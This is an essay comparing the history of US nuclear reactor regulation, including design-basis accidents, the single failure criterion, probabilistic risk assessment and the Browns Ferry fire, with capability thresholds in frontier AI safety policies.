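# Design-basis and risk-informed nuclear regulation as a precedent for AI capability thresholds

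## Reactor accidents, AI capabilities and the comparison between them

A safety regulator can write rules for a dangerous machine in two ways. It can name particular accidents and require the machine to survive them, or it can limit how often a serious accident may happen and require a calculation showing that the machine meets the limit. The United States began licensing commercial power reactors in the 1950s under rules of the first kind, and over about fifty years its regulators added calculated probabilities while keeping those rules. Companies that build the most capable AI models now write safety rules too. Most of these rules tie precautions to what a model can do, and most state no probability that the model will cause harm. In this respect they appear to resemble reactor rules from the 1960s. If the resemblance is real, the history of nuclear regulation may offer some evidence about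 when probabilities are worth adding.

The comparison is with the licensing of power reactors, in which officials must decide what a company has to show them before it can run a useful and hazardous machine. People also compare AI with nuclear weapons and arms control, but arms control deals with governments that already have a weapon, or want one, and need some way to check on each other.

### Why a reactor can melt after it has shut down

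A nuclear power plant splits heavy atoms such as uranium to make heat, which it uses to produce steam and generate electricity. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. Operators cannot turn off this heat, which engineers call decay heat.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, puts decay heat at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2 percent within an hour and 1 percent within a day. (The glossary entry *decay heat* from BASE, the German federal office for nuclear waste safety, gives about 5 percent for the first seconds.) On the handbook's figures, a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 70 megawatts just after it stops. A day later it produces about 10, enough to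 boil away roughly four kilograms of water every second. The decline then slows, because the fuel contains hundreds of kinds of radioactive atom and the ones that decay fastest go first. The heat stays significant for weeks or even months.

A reactor therefore needs cooling long after it stops generating electricity, and by the late 1960s the accident that most worried American engineers was a failure of this cooling. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the standard version. A large pipe that feeds water to the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel, breaks open and the water escapes. An emergency cooling system should then push fresh water in. If that also fails, decay heat builds up until the fuel melts. Core damage means severe harm to the fuel from overheating, and full melting is its worst form. Analysts count an accident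 as core damage a little before melting starts, when water no longer covers the core and is not about to return.

Core damage ruins the plant, but it harms the public only if radioactive material then gets out. The core sits in a thick steel pressure vessel inside the containment, a sealed, heavily built structure designed to hold in whatever escapes from the vessel. For the small early reactors, experts were confident that the containment would prevent a massive release even if the whole core melted through the vessel. They lost some of that confidence as plants grew, because larger cores made more decay heat and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion.

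In 1966 the government set up a task force on the problem under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In its October 1967 report, the task force called a meltdown improbable and the emergency cooling designs reliable. It also conceded that the containment might not hold if emergency cooling failed, because molten fuel could melt through the concrete floor or set off a steam or chemical explosion. This finding, which Walker and Wellock treat as a milestone, was important because officials had counted the containment as independent of all other safeguards, and it now depended on the emergency cooling working.

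Two later accidents show that core damage can lead to very different levels of public harm. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment held. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor had no containment building, and the explosion spread radioactive material across parts of the Soviet Union and Europe.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The first American regulator of reactors was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member body that Congress created in 1946, mainly to run the weapons programme and keep its secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: continuing to make weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock, both historians on the staff of the present regulator, conclude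 that these jobs proved incompatible inside one agency, and that the AEC gradually lost credibility on safety because it gave priority to the first two.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) felt pressure to promote nuclear power from the start. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, worried that it would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's outside panel of safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway, which infuriated its overseers in Congress.

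The AEC required a permit application to give "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public." It did not define "undue" with a number. The technology was too new and the designs too varied for universal standards, so the staff and the advisory committee judged applications case by case. The committee's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, acknowledged in 1956 that "the determination that the hazard is acceptably low is a matter of competent judgment." Though this sounds evasive now, it was accurate, because nobody then had a working method for calculating the chance of a reactor accident, and there were few power reactors to learn from.

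By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry, meanwhile, complained that licensing took too long, and after the oil embargo of 1973 President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would concentrate on licensing nuclear plants. In 1974 Congress split the AEC into two new bodies, one for research and development and one for regulation. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), opened in January 1975. It took over the AEC's licensing, rulemaking and existing rules, but had no duty to promote the industry.

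The NRC, which still regulates American reactors, is changing its rules quickly. In September 2026, it proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing and oversight regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). One stated aim is to rely more on what the agency calls risk-informed approaches. Under the same order, the NRC has also issued a narrower final rule that makes it easier for a company to reuse safety approvals that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has given to a demonstration reactor of the same design.

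### A stated load and a stated chance of collapse

A bridge example helps explain the technical term "risk-informed". Suppose a county requires every new bridge to carry a 40-tonne truck. An engineer can check the drawings against that load or drive such a truck across, and the bridge passes or fails without anyone calculating how likely it is to collapse. Suppose the county instead requires that the chance of collapse in any year stay below one in 100,000. (Both figures are invented.) Driving a truck across can't establish whether the bridge meets that limit. Someone has to list the ways the bridge can fail, such as overloading, rust, a flood that scours the riverbed from under a pier, or a barge that hits a pier. They must then estimate how often each happens and how the bridge would respond, and add up the results.

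The 40-tonne rule is a deterministic criterion, a requirement that a design must meet for specified events, without any calculation of probability. It is simple to enforce and hard to dispute, but it does not protect against the flood. The rule still reflects a judgment about likelihood, because whoever chose 40 tonnes over 400 presumably thought that 400-tonne trucks were too rare to design for.

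The one-in-100,000 rule is a probabilistic criterion, and it covers the flood as well as the truck. Its weakness is that the risk estimate can be no better than the list of hazards used to calculate it. An engineer who forgets about barges will report that the bridge is safer than it is, and no one will be able to tell from the final number that barges were left out.

For reactors, such a rule needs a calculation called a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC booklet on the first full-scale PRA, lists the three questions a PRA must answer: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? One common result is the core damage frequency, the calculated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so a frequency of one in 10,000 would mean about one such accident a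 century across a fleet of 100 reactors.

In March 1999 the NRC's commissioners approved a white paper defining the agency's terms, which its secretary circulated as Vietti-Cook (1999), *Staff Requirements*. According to the white paper, the older, deterministic method explicitly answers only two of the three questions, what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. It postulates a set of accidents and requires safety systems that can prevent them or limit the damage. It addresses likelihood only implicitly, through the choice of which accidents to postulate. The county's 40-tonne figure works the same way.

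The white paper also distinguishes two ways of using a PRA. A risk-based decision rests solely on the numerical result, while a risk-informed decision also takes into account the deterministic criteria, engineering judgment and operating experience. A risk-informed county would keep its 40-tonne rule, but it might learn from the calculation that floods threaten its bridges far more than trucks do, and move its inspectors from the deck to the piers. It might also find that part of the rule adds no safety and drop that part. A risk-based county would scrap the rule and open any bridge whose calculated chance of collapse was below the limit.

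The NRC's commissioners endorsed the risk-informed approach but declined to endorse the risk-based one. According to Vietti-Cook's memorandum, they considered such heavy reliance on the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) impracticable for reactors because of the uncertainties in PRA. They singled out uncertainty about completeness, meaning that the analysis may omit a way an accident could happen. They did allow calculated probabilities as proof of compliance with certain narrower criteria, such as limits on radiation dose.

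They also kept defense in depth, which means providing several successive protections, such as emergency cooling and containment, so that safety does not rest on any one of them. This partly guards against errors in the risk calculations. If the calculated chance of losing the cooling turns out to be wrong, the containment building still surrounds the vessel. The Ergen report was unwelcome because it meant that one failure could undermine the next protection.

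The debate over these approaches continues. The E&E News article *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* describes a long-running argument within the NRC and the AEC between defense in depth and a later rival strategy. It reports that the NRC still considers both critical to its safety rulings on advanced reactors.

### Capability thresholds and the two questions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, that triggers specified safeguards or a halt when a model crosses it. A typical threshold might be the ability to give a person with modest scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. If a model can do this, the developer's own framework might call for tighter security around the model and stronger filters on its answers. Developers check whether a model has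 crossed a threshold with capability evaluations, which test whether it can do a dangerous task or help a person do it.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. A hypothetical rule might allow a model's release only if it adds no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. This corresponds to the bridge with a stated chance of collapse. To apply the rule, a developer would have to estimate who would misuse the model, how often they would succeed, and how well the safeguards would stop them. A capability threshold spares the developer from making that estimate, much as the 40-tonne rule spares the county from estimating the bridge's chance of collapse.

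Capability thresholds resemble the early, deterministic stage of reactor regulation in that they contain no probabilities. This is weak evidence of a deeper similarity, because plenty of rules contain no probabilities and have nothing else in common with reactor licensing. A better test is whether the thresholds serve the same function. A deterministic reactor criterion specifies an accident and requires the owner to show that the plant's protections can cope with it. A capability threshold describes how dangerous the model has become, and a developer could establish that very carefully while showing little about whether the safeguards would hold.

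The dates in the nuclear record suggest that probabilistic criteria take a long time to become credible. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but no one systematically quantified reactor accident probabilities until 1975. In 1999, after more than two decades of further work on the method and with a large body of operating data, the commissioners still would not base decisions on the estimated risk alone. Part of the difficulty is that severe accidents are rare. The white paper notes that some failures happen often enough to count, but that there may be little or no data on core damage, so analysts have to predict its frequency.

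Capability thresholds may closely resemble the AEC's early criteria, yet AI may still lack whatever eventually made the reactor calculations worth using. Analysts can count pump and valve failures because these parts fail in similar ways for decades, whereas frontier models stay the same for much less time.

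## Design-basis accidents and deterministic criteria

The first American rule for reactor safety was about distance. In 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee, the forerunner of the advisory committee that later reviewed power plants. Under the physicist Edward Teller, the committee proposed a formula for how much empty land a reactor needed around it, which Bartel gives as:

exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

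Hanford B, a reactor in Washington State that made plutonium for weapons, ran at 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, and a hundredth of that is 5, so nobody should live within 5 miles. Since the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the formula in effect required the same amount of land for each megawatt, a little under a third of a square mile.

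The NRC training manual *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)* describes the hypothetical accident on which the formula was based. The fuel overheats or melts, the cooling system ruptures, and radioactive material escapes from a fairly ordinary building. The calculated dose outside the circle had to stay below 300 rem, roughly the level at which radiation begins to kill, unless people there could evacuate.

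The committee defended the formula by arguing that, "in our present state of knowledge," it could not possibly recommend that people settle any closer. An AEC veteran later called the formula "very conservative" and, for the reactors of his own day, "very unrealistic". Under the formula, a reactor's owner could improve safety only by acquiring more land or running at lower power.

Even Hanford was too small for circles of the required size, which ran past the edge of the reservation, and the government needed the plutonium for the Cold War. The committee asked General Electric, which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any. *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a 1955 paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for a conference in Geneva, stated that any system "can be defeated by a great enough fool".

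The formula was worse for electricity companies. A plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, a common size today, would need an uninhabited area with a radius of 17.3 miles, or about 940 square miles. Few American sites could offer that, and land near the cities that would use the power was expensive. McCullough and colleagues accepted that remote sites often made no economic sense, and recommended gas-tight buildings and standby cooling systems.

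The AEC had already begun to accept containment buildings in place of distance from cities. In 1952 it let the Navy's contractor put a reactor inside a sealed steel sphere 19 miles from Schenectady, New York. The first large privately owned plants followed, including Indian Point, 24 miles north of New York City. Every commercial plant the AEC approved for construction had a containment building, and in 1958 it turned down a small reactor near Piqua, Ohio, because the design lacked one.

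### The maximum credible accident

Once reactors relied on a containment building instead of distance to protect the public, the AEC had to decide what the building must withstand. If it assumed the worst conceivable accident with nothing to contain it, reactors would have to be hundreds of miles from any city. They could go anywhere if engineers could protect against every possible accident, but the AEC would then have to trust those engineers to overlook nothing and to build equipment that never failed.

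In 1959 the AEC proposed a middle course, the maximum credible accident, meaning the worst accident its reviewers thought could realistically happen. The NRC course describes this choice as subjective. In its 1962 site rules, the AEC dropped the phrase but kept the idea in a footnote, which required applicants to assume a release of radioactive material at least as hazardous as that from any accident "considered credible".

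The applicant then calculated doses. Following AEC guidance, it assumed that all the radioactive noble gases, half the iodine and other halogens, and 1 percent of the solids escaped from the fuel into the containment, which stayed intact and leaked at its design rate. The exclusion area had to be large enough that a person standing at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. Because the required distance now depended on this calculation, a company could reduce it by building a tighter containment or adding equipment to clean the air inside.

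A 1962 proposal for two reactors at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City, tested how far this could go. AEC staff calculated that even if every safeguard worked, the containment would have to leak no more than about a ten-thousandth of a cubic foot per minute. They doubted anyone could build one so tight. The utility, Consolidated Edison, withdrew its application late the following year, saying it could buy cheaper power from Labrador.

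The results depended heavily on which safeguards the AEC agreed to count. When it approved the San Onofre plant in California in 1963, it counted emergency cooling and assumed that only 6 percent of the core would melt, which cut the assumed release by 94 percent. A year later its advisory committee rejected counting emergency cooling in this way, because it "might not function for several reasons". In its published criteria, the AEC treated the balance between safeguards and isolation as provisional and expected experience at working plants to provide a firmer basis for setting it.

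### Four steps of a design-basis analysis

Regulators went from considering a single worst accident to considering a list of design-basis accidents, which are postulated events that the owner must show the plant can withstand. Much of the list came from concerns about particular sites. Reviewers first considered tornadoes for a plant in Arkansas, hurricanes for one in Florida and earthquakes for plants in California, and then asked about them elsewhere. After a tornado cut all five power lines to the Dresden plant in Illinois, which had no emergency generator for its main electrical systems, the AEC began to expect diesel generators on site.

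To analyze each accident, the engineer postulates a credible initiating event, assumes that one piece of safety equipment also fails, calculates the consequences using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and compares the result with an acceptance limit. Typical initiating events are a major pipe rupture, the ejection of a control rod from the core, and the stoppage of a main coolant pump. The term "accident" is a little misleading. The physicist Robert Budnitz, whom Bartel quotes, calls a design-basis accident "an initiator for an event", because the safety equipment is meant to stop it from becoming a disaster.

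The assumed failure comes from the single failure criterion, the rule that a safety function must still work if any one component fails. Suppose one pump can deliver all the emergency water a reactor needs. A plant with only that pump fails the criterion, but adding a second may be enough to meet it. If both pumps draw power from the same diesel generator, however, the plant still fails, because losing the generator stops both. The AEC's 1967 wording covered this case by counting several failures with one cause as a single failure. The owner therefore needs two generators as well, and must check the cables, valves and control circuits for any other single failure that would stop both pumps.

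Designers of nuclear submarines had worked in a similar way since the early 1950s. A crew at sea cannot move away from its reactor, so the Navy assumed that equipment would break and gave each safety function more than one component. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a 1965 draft of the AEC's general design criteria for civilian plants applied the criterion to the systems that shut the reactor down. The 1967 draft extended it to electric power, the removal of decay heat, and the cooling of the core and containment. The criterion became basic to American licensing, though the NRC has relaxed it in recent years.

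The single failure criterion also tells designers when they can stop adding backup systems. Johnson, a PRA analyst who works on new reactor designs, points out in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* that a general preference for backups does not settle whether a plant needs two, three or four emergency cooling systems. By convention, the criterion settles the number at two if one system is enough to do the job.

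### A break in the largest pipe

The best-known use of the method is the analysis of a large pipe break. The regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) covers US reactors cooled by ordinary water, and the limits below were still in force in July 2026. The regulation requires owners to analyse breaks of different sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water escaping from both ends.

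Such a break empties much of the water from the reactor vessel in a short time. The chain reaction stops, but the decay heat does not. McCullough and colleagues gave a rough formula for it, in which P₀ is the reactor's earlier power and t is the number of seconds since shutdown:

decay heat = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

For a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, the 1955 formula gives about 84 megawatts of decay heat 100 seconds after shutdown. The method that the AEC prescribed in 1974 requires analysts to multiply decay heat by 1.2, which would raise that figure to about 100 megawatts, although analysts now use decay curves that are more exact than the 1955 formula. The method also requires pessimistic assumptions about how much emergency water reaches the bottom of the vessel.

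The engineer also assumes that one safety component fails. For example, a diesel generator might not start, leaving only one of the two emergency pumps working. That pump has to refill the vessel before the fuel gets too hot.

The acceptance limits mostly concern the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which turns the metal into brittle oxide and releases flammable hydrogen and more heat. In the calculation, the hottest point of the cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's original thickness anywhere. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the radioactive material left in the core requires it.

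The purpose is to keep the core in a coolable shape, and the temperature and oxidation limits are proxies that engineers can calculate more easily. If the cladding becomes too brittle, it may shatter when cold water reaches it, and the fuel may fall into a heap that water can't flow through.

Suppose the calculated peak temperature is 2,100 °F for one hypothetical plant and 2,250 °F for another. Only the first meets the temperature limit. The second plant's owner must improve the cooling system or run the reactor at lower power. Arguing that large pipes almost never break would not exempt the owner, because the frequency of the break is not part of the test.

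The rule does, however, use probability in one place. Since 1988, owners have been allowed to replace the prescribed pessimistic computer model with a realistic one if they estimate its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. This probability assumes that the pipe has already broken, so owners still do not have to estimate how likely a break is.

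### The probability inside "credible"

The AEC chose which accidents to put on the list by judging how probable they were, as the county did with its 40-tonne truck. Bartel contrasts the loss of outside electric power, which the AEC considered credible, with a meteor strike, which it considered possible but not credible. A meteor could do far more damage, but the AEC left it off the list because it was so much less likely. Reviewers also apply stricter limits to more common events. Mishaps expected during a plant's lifetime must not damage the fuel, while reviewers accept limited damage from rarer accidents.

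The steel pressure vessel shows how much could depend on such a judgment. If the vessel burst, the core could melt and the containment could fail in the same accident. Engineers traditionally treated a burst as not credible because vessels were made and inspected with care, so containments in the United States are not designed to survive one. In November 1965, after a large heat exchanger had failed in a test and British researchers had raised doubts, the AEC's advisory committee asked for ways to limit the consequences of a burst vessel. AEC and industry representatives strongly objected. In 1974 the committee estimated the probability of vessel failure at below one in a million per year. This supported the earlier judgment, which builders had relied on for well over a decade without a numerical estimate.

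The AEC treated accidents beyond the design basis in much the same way when it assessed the environmental effects of new plants. According to Wellock, it left out the worst of them because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million, too low to be credible. The newly created Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support this claim with more than judgment.

Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that reactor safety became "probabilistic" only after 1966, when experts could no longer count on the containment to hold in every accident and had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely. The AEC and its laboratories did change how they argued for reactor safety, but Weinberg's date seems too late. Even before 1966, they knew that a burst vessel could defeat the containment, and they set that accident aside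 because they thought it so improbable.

### Rules that work without failure data

The method suited the 1950s because it needed no accident statistics. Teller's committee said in 1950 that it would no longer be concerned if the chance of disaster were shown to be one in a million, but General Electric tried to calculate such probabilities and failed. Engineers could still calculate the pressure that a burst pipe would create inside a building and specify a building strong enough to hold it.

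Because the criteria concern specified events, other people can also test them. In 1967 the Ergen task force concluded that engineers already knew enough to predict the main effects of a large pipe break. In 1971 the AEC released the results of a small experiment in Idaho that used a nine-inch-wide vessel and electrically heated rods in place of fuel. When the experimenters simulated a break, escaping steam kept the emergency water out. The AEC issued interim criteria and then held 125 days of hearings over 23 months, in which critics of the industry cross-examined its engineers. The transcript and exhibits ran to more than 22,000 pages.

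The 1971 experiment was a poor model of a real plant, which has several cooling loops. When experimenters added a loop in 1973 to represent the unbroken ones, the water reached the simulated core every time. The criteria that came out of the hearings still had consequences for owners. According to the NRC course, the AEC and its successor reviewed emergency cooling at every operating plant between 1971 and 1974 and, where necessary, required better equipment or lower power. Indian Point 1 shut down in October 1974 because its emergency cooling was inadequate. The regulator would have found it much harder to act if it had needed to prove that the plant's total risk was excessive, because nobody could yet calculate that risk convincingly.

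Passing a specified test is weaker evidence than it looks if the test conditions differ from those of the accident. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had tested certain valves in a backup water system many times, always successfully. The valves failed in a 1985 incident, when they faced a large pressure difference that the tests had not reproduced and for which nobody had adjusted their switches.

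### Failures the list leaves out

A list of design-basis accidents does not rank them by importance. The plant's owner must meet the limits for every accident on the list, and the large pipe break received a great deal of attention because it placed such severe demands on the equipment. General Electric complained in the 1960s that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents, and later risk studies and the accident at Three Mile Island supported that complaint.

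Some of the protection against large pipe breaks created other safety problems. Owners had installed heavy restraints to stop a broken pipe from whipping and barriers to block jets of escaping water. By the early 1980s the NRC recognised that this hardware got in the way of inspectors, exposed workers to more radiation, and could overstress the pipes if workers reinstalled it incorrectly. In 1984 it allowed owners to leave pipe whip and water jets out of the design basis if they could show that the pipe was extremely unlikely to rupture.

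The single failure criterion has a more serious gap, because it covers only one failure at a time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of two pumps fails once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If the pumps also share a manufacturing defect that disables both once in 1,000 demands, the defect causes about ten times as many double failures as coincidence does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Under the AEC's wording it counts as one failure, but designers can apply that wording only to shared causes they have thought of. When the AEC adopted its general design criteria in 1971, it listed failures of this kind among the matters for which it had not yet developed criteria.

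E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, had raised one such case in 1969. Every plant has occasional disturbances, such as a loss of the water supply to its steam system, after which control rods must stop the chain reaction. Epler estimated that the rods would fail to do so about once in 1,000 attempts. With one disturbance per plant per year and the 1,000 reactors some people then expected, such a failure would happen about once a year. His estimate included common-cause failures, in which a shared defect disables several components at once, as had happened to the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. All four American reactor manufacturers replied that the accident was not credible, and the dispute lasted about 15 years.

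Defense in depth was the AEC's main protection against whatever the list missed. The NRC course describes seven layers between the radioactive material and the public. The ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the material, cladding surrounds the pellets, and the steel vessel and pipes enclose the cooling water. The containment building surrounds all of these. The other three layers are an exclusion area, a thinly populated zone with an evacuation plan, and a minimum distance to the nearest sizeable town. These outer layers preserve part of Teller's approach. A strong containment building may help in an accident that nobody postulated, because it can hold in radioactive material whichever fault released it.

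The protection is weaker if one accident can defeat several layers, as the Ergen report had shown for emergency cooling and containment. General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that containment designers could assume it would work. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, answered that the company did not see the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for more reliable cooling, but it did soften one draft criterion. The 1965 draft had required a containment that would hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The version it adopted in 1971 required designers to allow for degraded cooling "but not total failure". None of the 1971 criteria dealt with a melted core.

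## Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is an attempt to put a nuclear plant's hazards on a common scale, so that its owner can decide whether to spend the next million dollars on pipes, diesel generators or fire doors. A list of design-basis accidents does not provide enough information to make that choice.

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, started from the three questions that a PRA must answer and treated the answer as a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x that it would do, and the risk R is the whole list:

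R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

People often define risk as probability times consequence, but Kaplan and Garrick thought this was misleading. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-ten chance of killing one person and a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 10,000 people both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet few regulators would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the list of scenarios by severity and plot the chance of damage at or above each level.

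In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed a licensing limit in the form of a curve that allowed large releases of radioactive iodine only at low probabilities. According to Wellock, Farmer found the choice of design-basis accidents arbitrary and wanted regulators to consider a whole spectrum of accidents. He made the curve even stricter for the largest releases because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones.

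### Event trees, fault trees and failure data

A reactor's list of accident sequences may run to thousands, so analysts build it from smaller pieces. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out the order of the steps. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a pipe break or a loss of power from the grid, and draw an event tree. The tree splits at each safety system or operator action that the plant then needs, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe recovery or core damage.

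The analyst calculates the frequency of a sequence by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage, across all initiating events.

The probability of each branch usually comes from a fault tree, which works backward from the failure of a system to its possible causes, then to the causes of those, down to single parts such as valves and relays. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so small probabilities roughly add. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Software can then find the smallest combinations of failed parts that would disable the system.

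In an example with invented figures, a diesel generator must run for 24 hours after the grid fails. The probability that it doesn't start is 0.006. It might start and then stop, at a rate of 0.0005 an hour, which comes to 0.012 over the day. It might also be out for maintenance when the grid fails, which adds another 0.012 if maintenance takes a little over four days a year. Any one of these would mean the generator fails to do its job, so its total probability of failure is about 0.03.

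Analysts can estimate numbers like these by counting failures. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) calculated the reliability of emergency power at 93 American reactors from the starts, running hours and failures that plants reported between 1998 and 2024. Core damage is too rare for its frequency to be estimated by counting, so a PRA estimates it from more common failures like these.

A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. A Level 2 PRA adds models of the containment and estimates how often radioactive material would escape. A Level 3 PRA adds weather, population and evacuation, and estimates injuries and contaminated land.

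Analysts should make realistic assumptions throughout a probabilistic risk assessment, whereas engineers make pessimistic ones in a design-basis analysis. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC guide (Siu, Stutzke et al., 2016), leaves any extra caution to the official who uses the result. An analyst who was pessimistic about pipes and realistic about fires would overstate the risk of pipe failures relative to fires. In practice, analysts often start with pessimistic assumptions to save time and refine only the accident sequences that look important, so anyone who reuses the model for another purpose has to check which parts were refined.

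### Two generators with a shared weakness

Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year on average. Siu and colleagues use the same figure as an example, and they caution that it does not mean one loss every 20 years, since 20 years is only the average gap. The plant has two backup generators, either of which is enough, and each fails with a probability of 0.03. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all its power with this frequency:

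0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

This is about once in 22,000 years. Now suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as bad fuel from the same delivery. The probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.003, and the probability that a generator fails for a reason of its own drops to 0.027:

0.05 × (0.003 + 0.027 × 0.027) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year

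The plant now loses all power about once in 5,400 years, four times as often as before, although each generator is just as reliable. Common-cause failures account for about four-fifths of these losses.

They also change how much extra equipment helps. The table gives the yearly frequency of losing all power, assuming a shared cause disables every generator at the plant.

| Generators | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
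|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

If generators fail independently, adding a third makes a total loss of power about 33 times less likely. If a tenth of failures have a common cause that disables all the generators, adding a third reduces the risk by only about a fifth, and the owner might do better to buy a generator of a different make or keep the fuel in separate tanks.

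Restoring power before the fuel overheats can still prevent core damage, so the event tree continues after the loss of power. If there is a one in ten chance that power is not restored in time, this sequence contributes 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a tenth of failures are shared. Halving the shared fraction gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and doubling it gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. Shared failures are rarer than single ones, so analysts have less data on them. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates common-cause failure parameters from American plant data through 2020.

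Some shared causes of failure are hard to foresee. Rubel (1976), in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, reviewed a set of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including a case in which pieces of fish clogged the cooling passages of emergency engine equipment. In another case, an engine room had too little heating for extreme cold, and three emergency generators failed to take up their load because their speed governors had become sluggish. Such cold also makes a grid failure more likely, so it affects the calculation above in two ways, because the generators fail together and they do so when the plant is most likely to need them.

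Rubel split the probability of a common-cause failure into three parts: the chance that a weakness exists, the chance that nobody finds and removes it in time, and the chance that a real emergency triggers it. He gave rough personal estimates for each. For the cold generators, multiplying his ranges gives a probability between one in 10 million and one in 20, which is too wide a range to be much use to an engineer.

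He also concluded that fault trees would have done little to reveal most of the causes he reviewed. He thought they were more promising for violent events, such as a storm or a burst component, where an analyst could trace the damage from one part to the next.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks. According to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal where cables passed through a wall. The fire spread through the cable spreading room, directly below the control room, and into the Unit 1 reactor building. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) records that thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit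 2's.

The plant had two redundant divisions of safety equipment, and the fire damaged control cables for both. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes this as unexpected and as a serious failure of the plant's safety programme. An analyst who had put the two divisions under an AND gate and treated them as independent would have multiplied their small failure probabilities and got a very small probability of losing both. To estimate the risk more accurately, the analyst would have needed to know which rooms the cables ran through.

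According to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, operators shut down the Unit 1 reactor at 12:51 pm, about half an hour after the fire began. Three minutes later they lost electrical boards that supplied cooling equipment. At about 1 pm the main steam valves closed, so steam from the decay heat could no longer reach the condenser, and the steam-driven pump that fed water to the reactor stopped.

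The operators then opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for a condensate booster pump, part of the plant's ordinary equipment, to push water in. At 6 pm the relief valves failed closed, the pressure rose, and only the control rod drive pumps could still supply water. The operators regained control of the valves at 9:50 pm and established normal shutdown cooling the next morning. The water stayed at least 1.22 metres above the fuel throughout, compared with the normal 5.08 metres.

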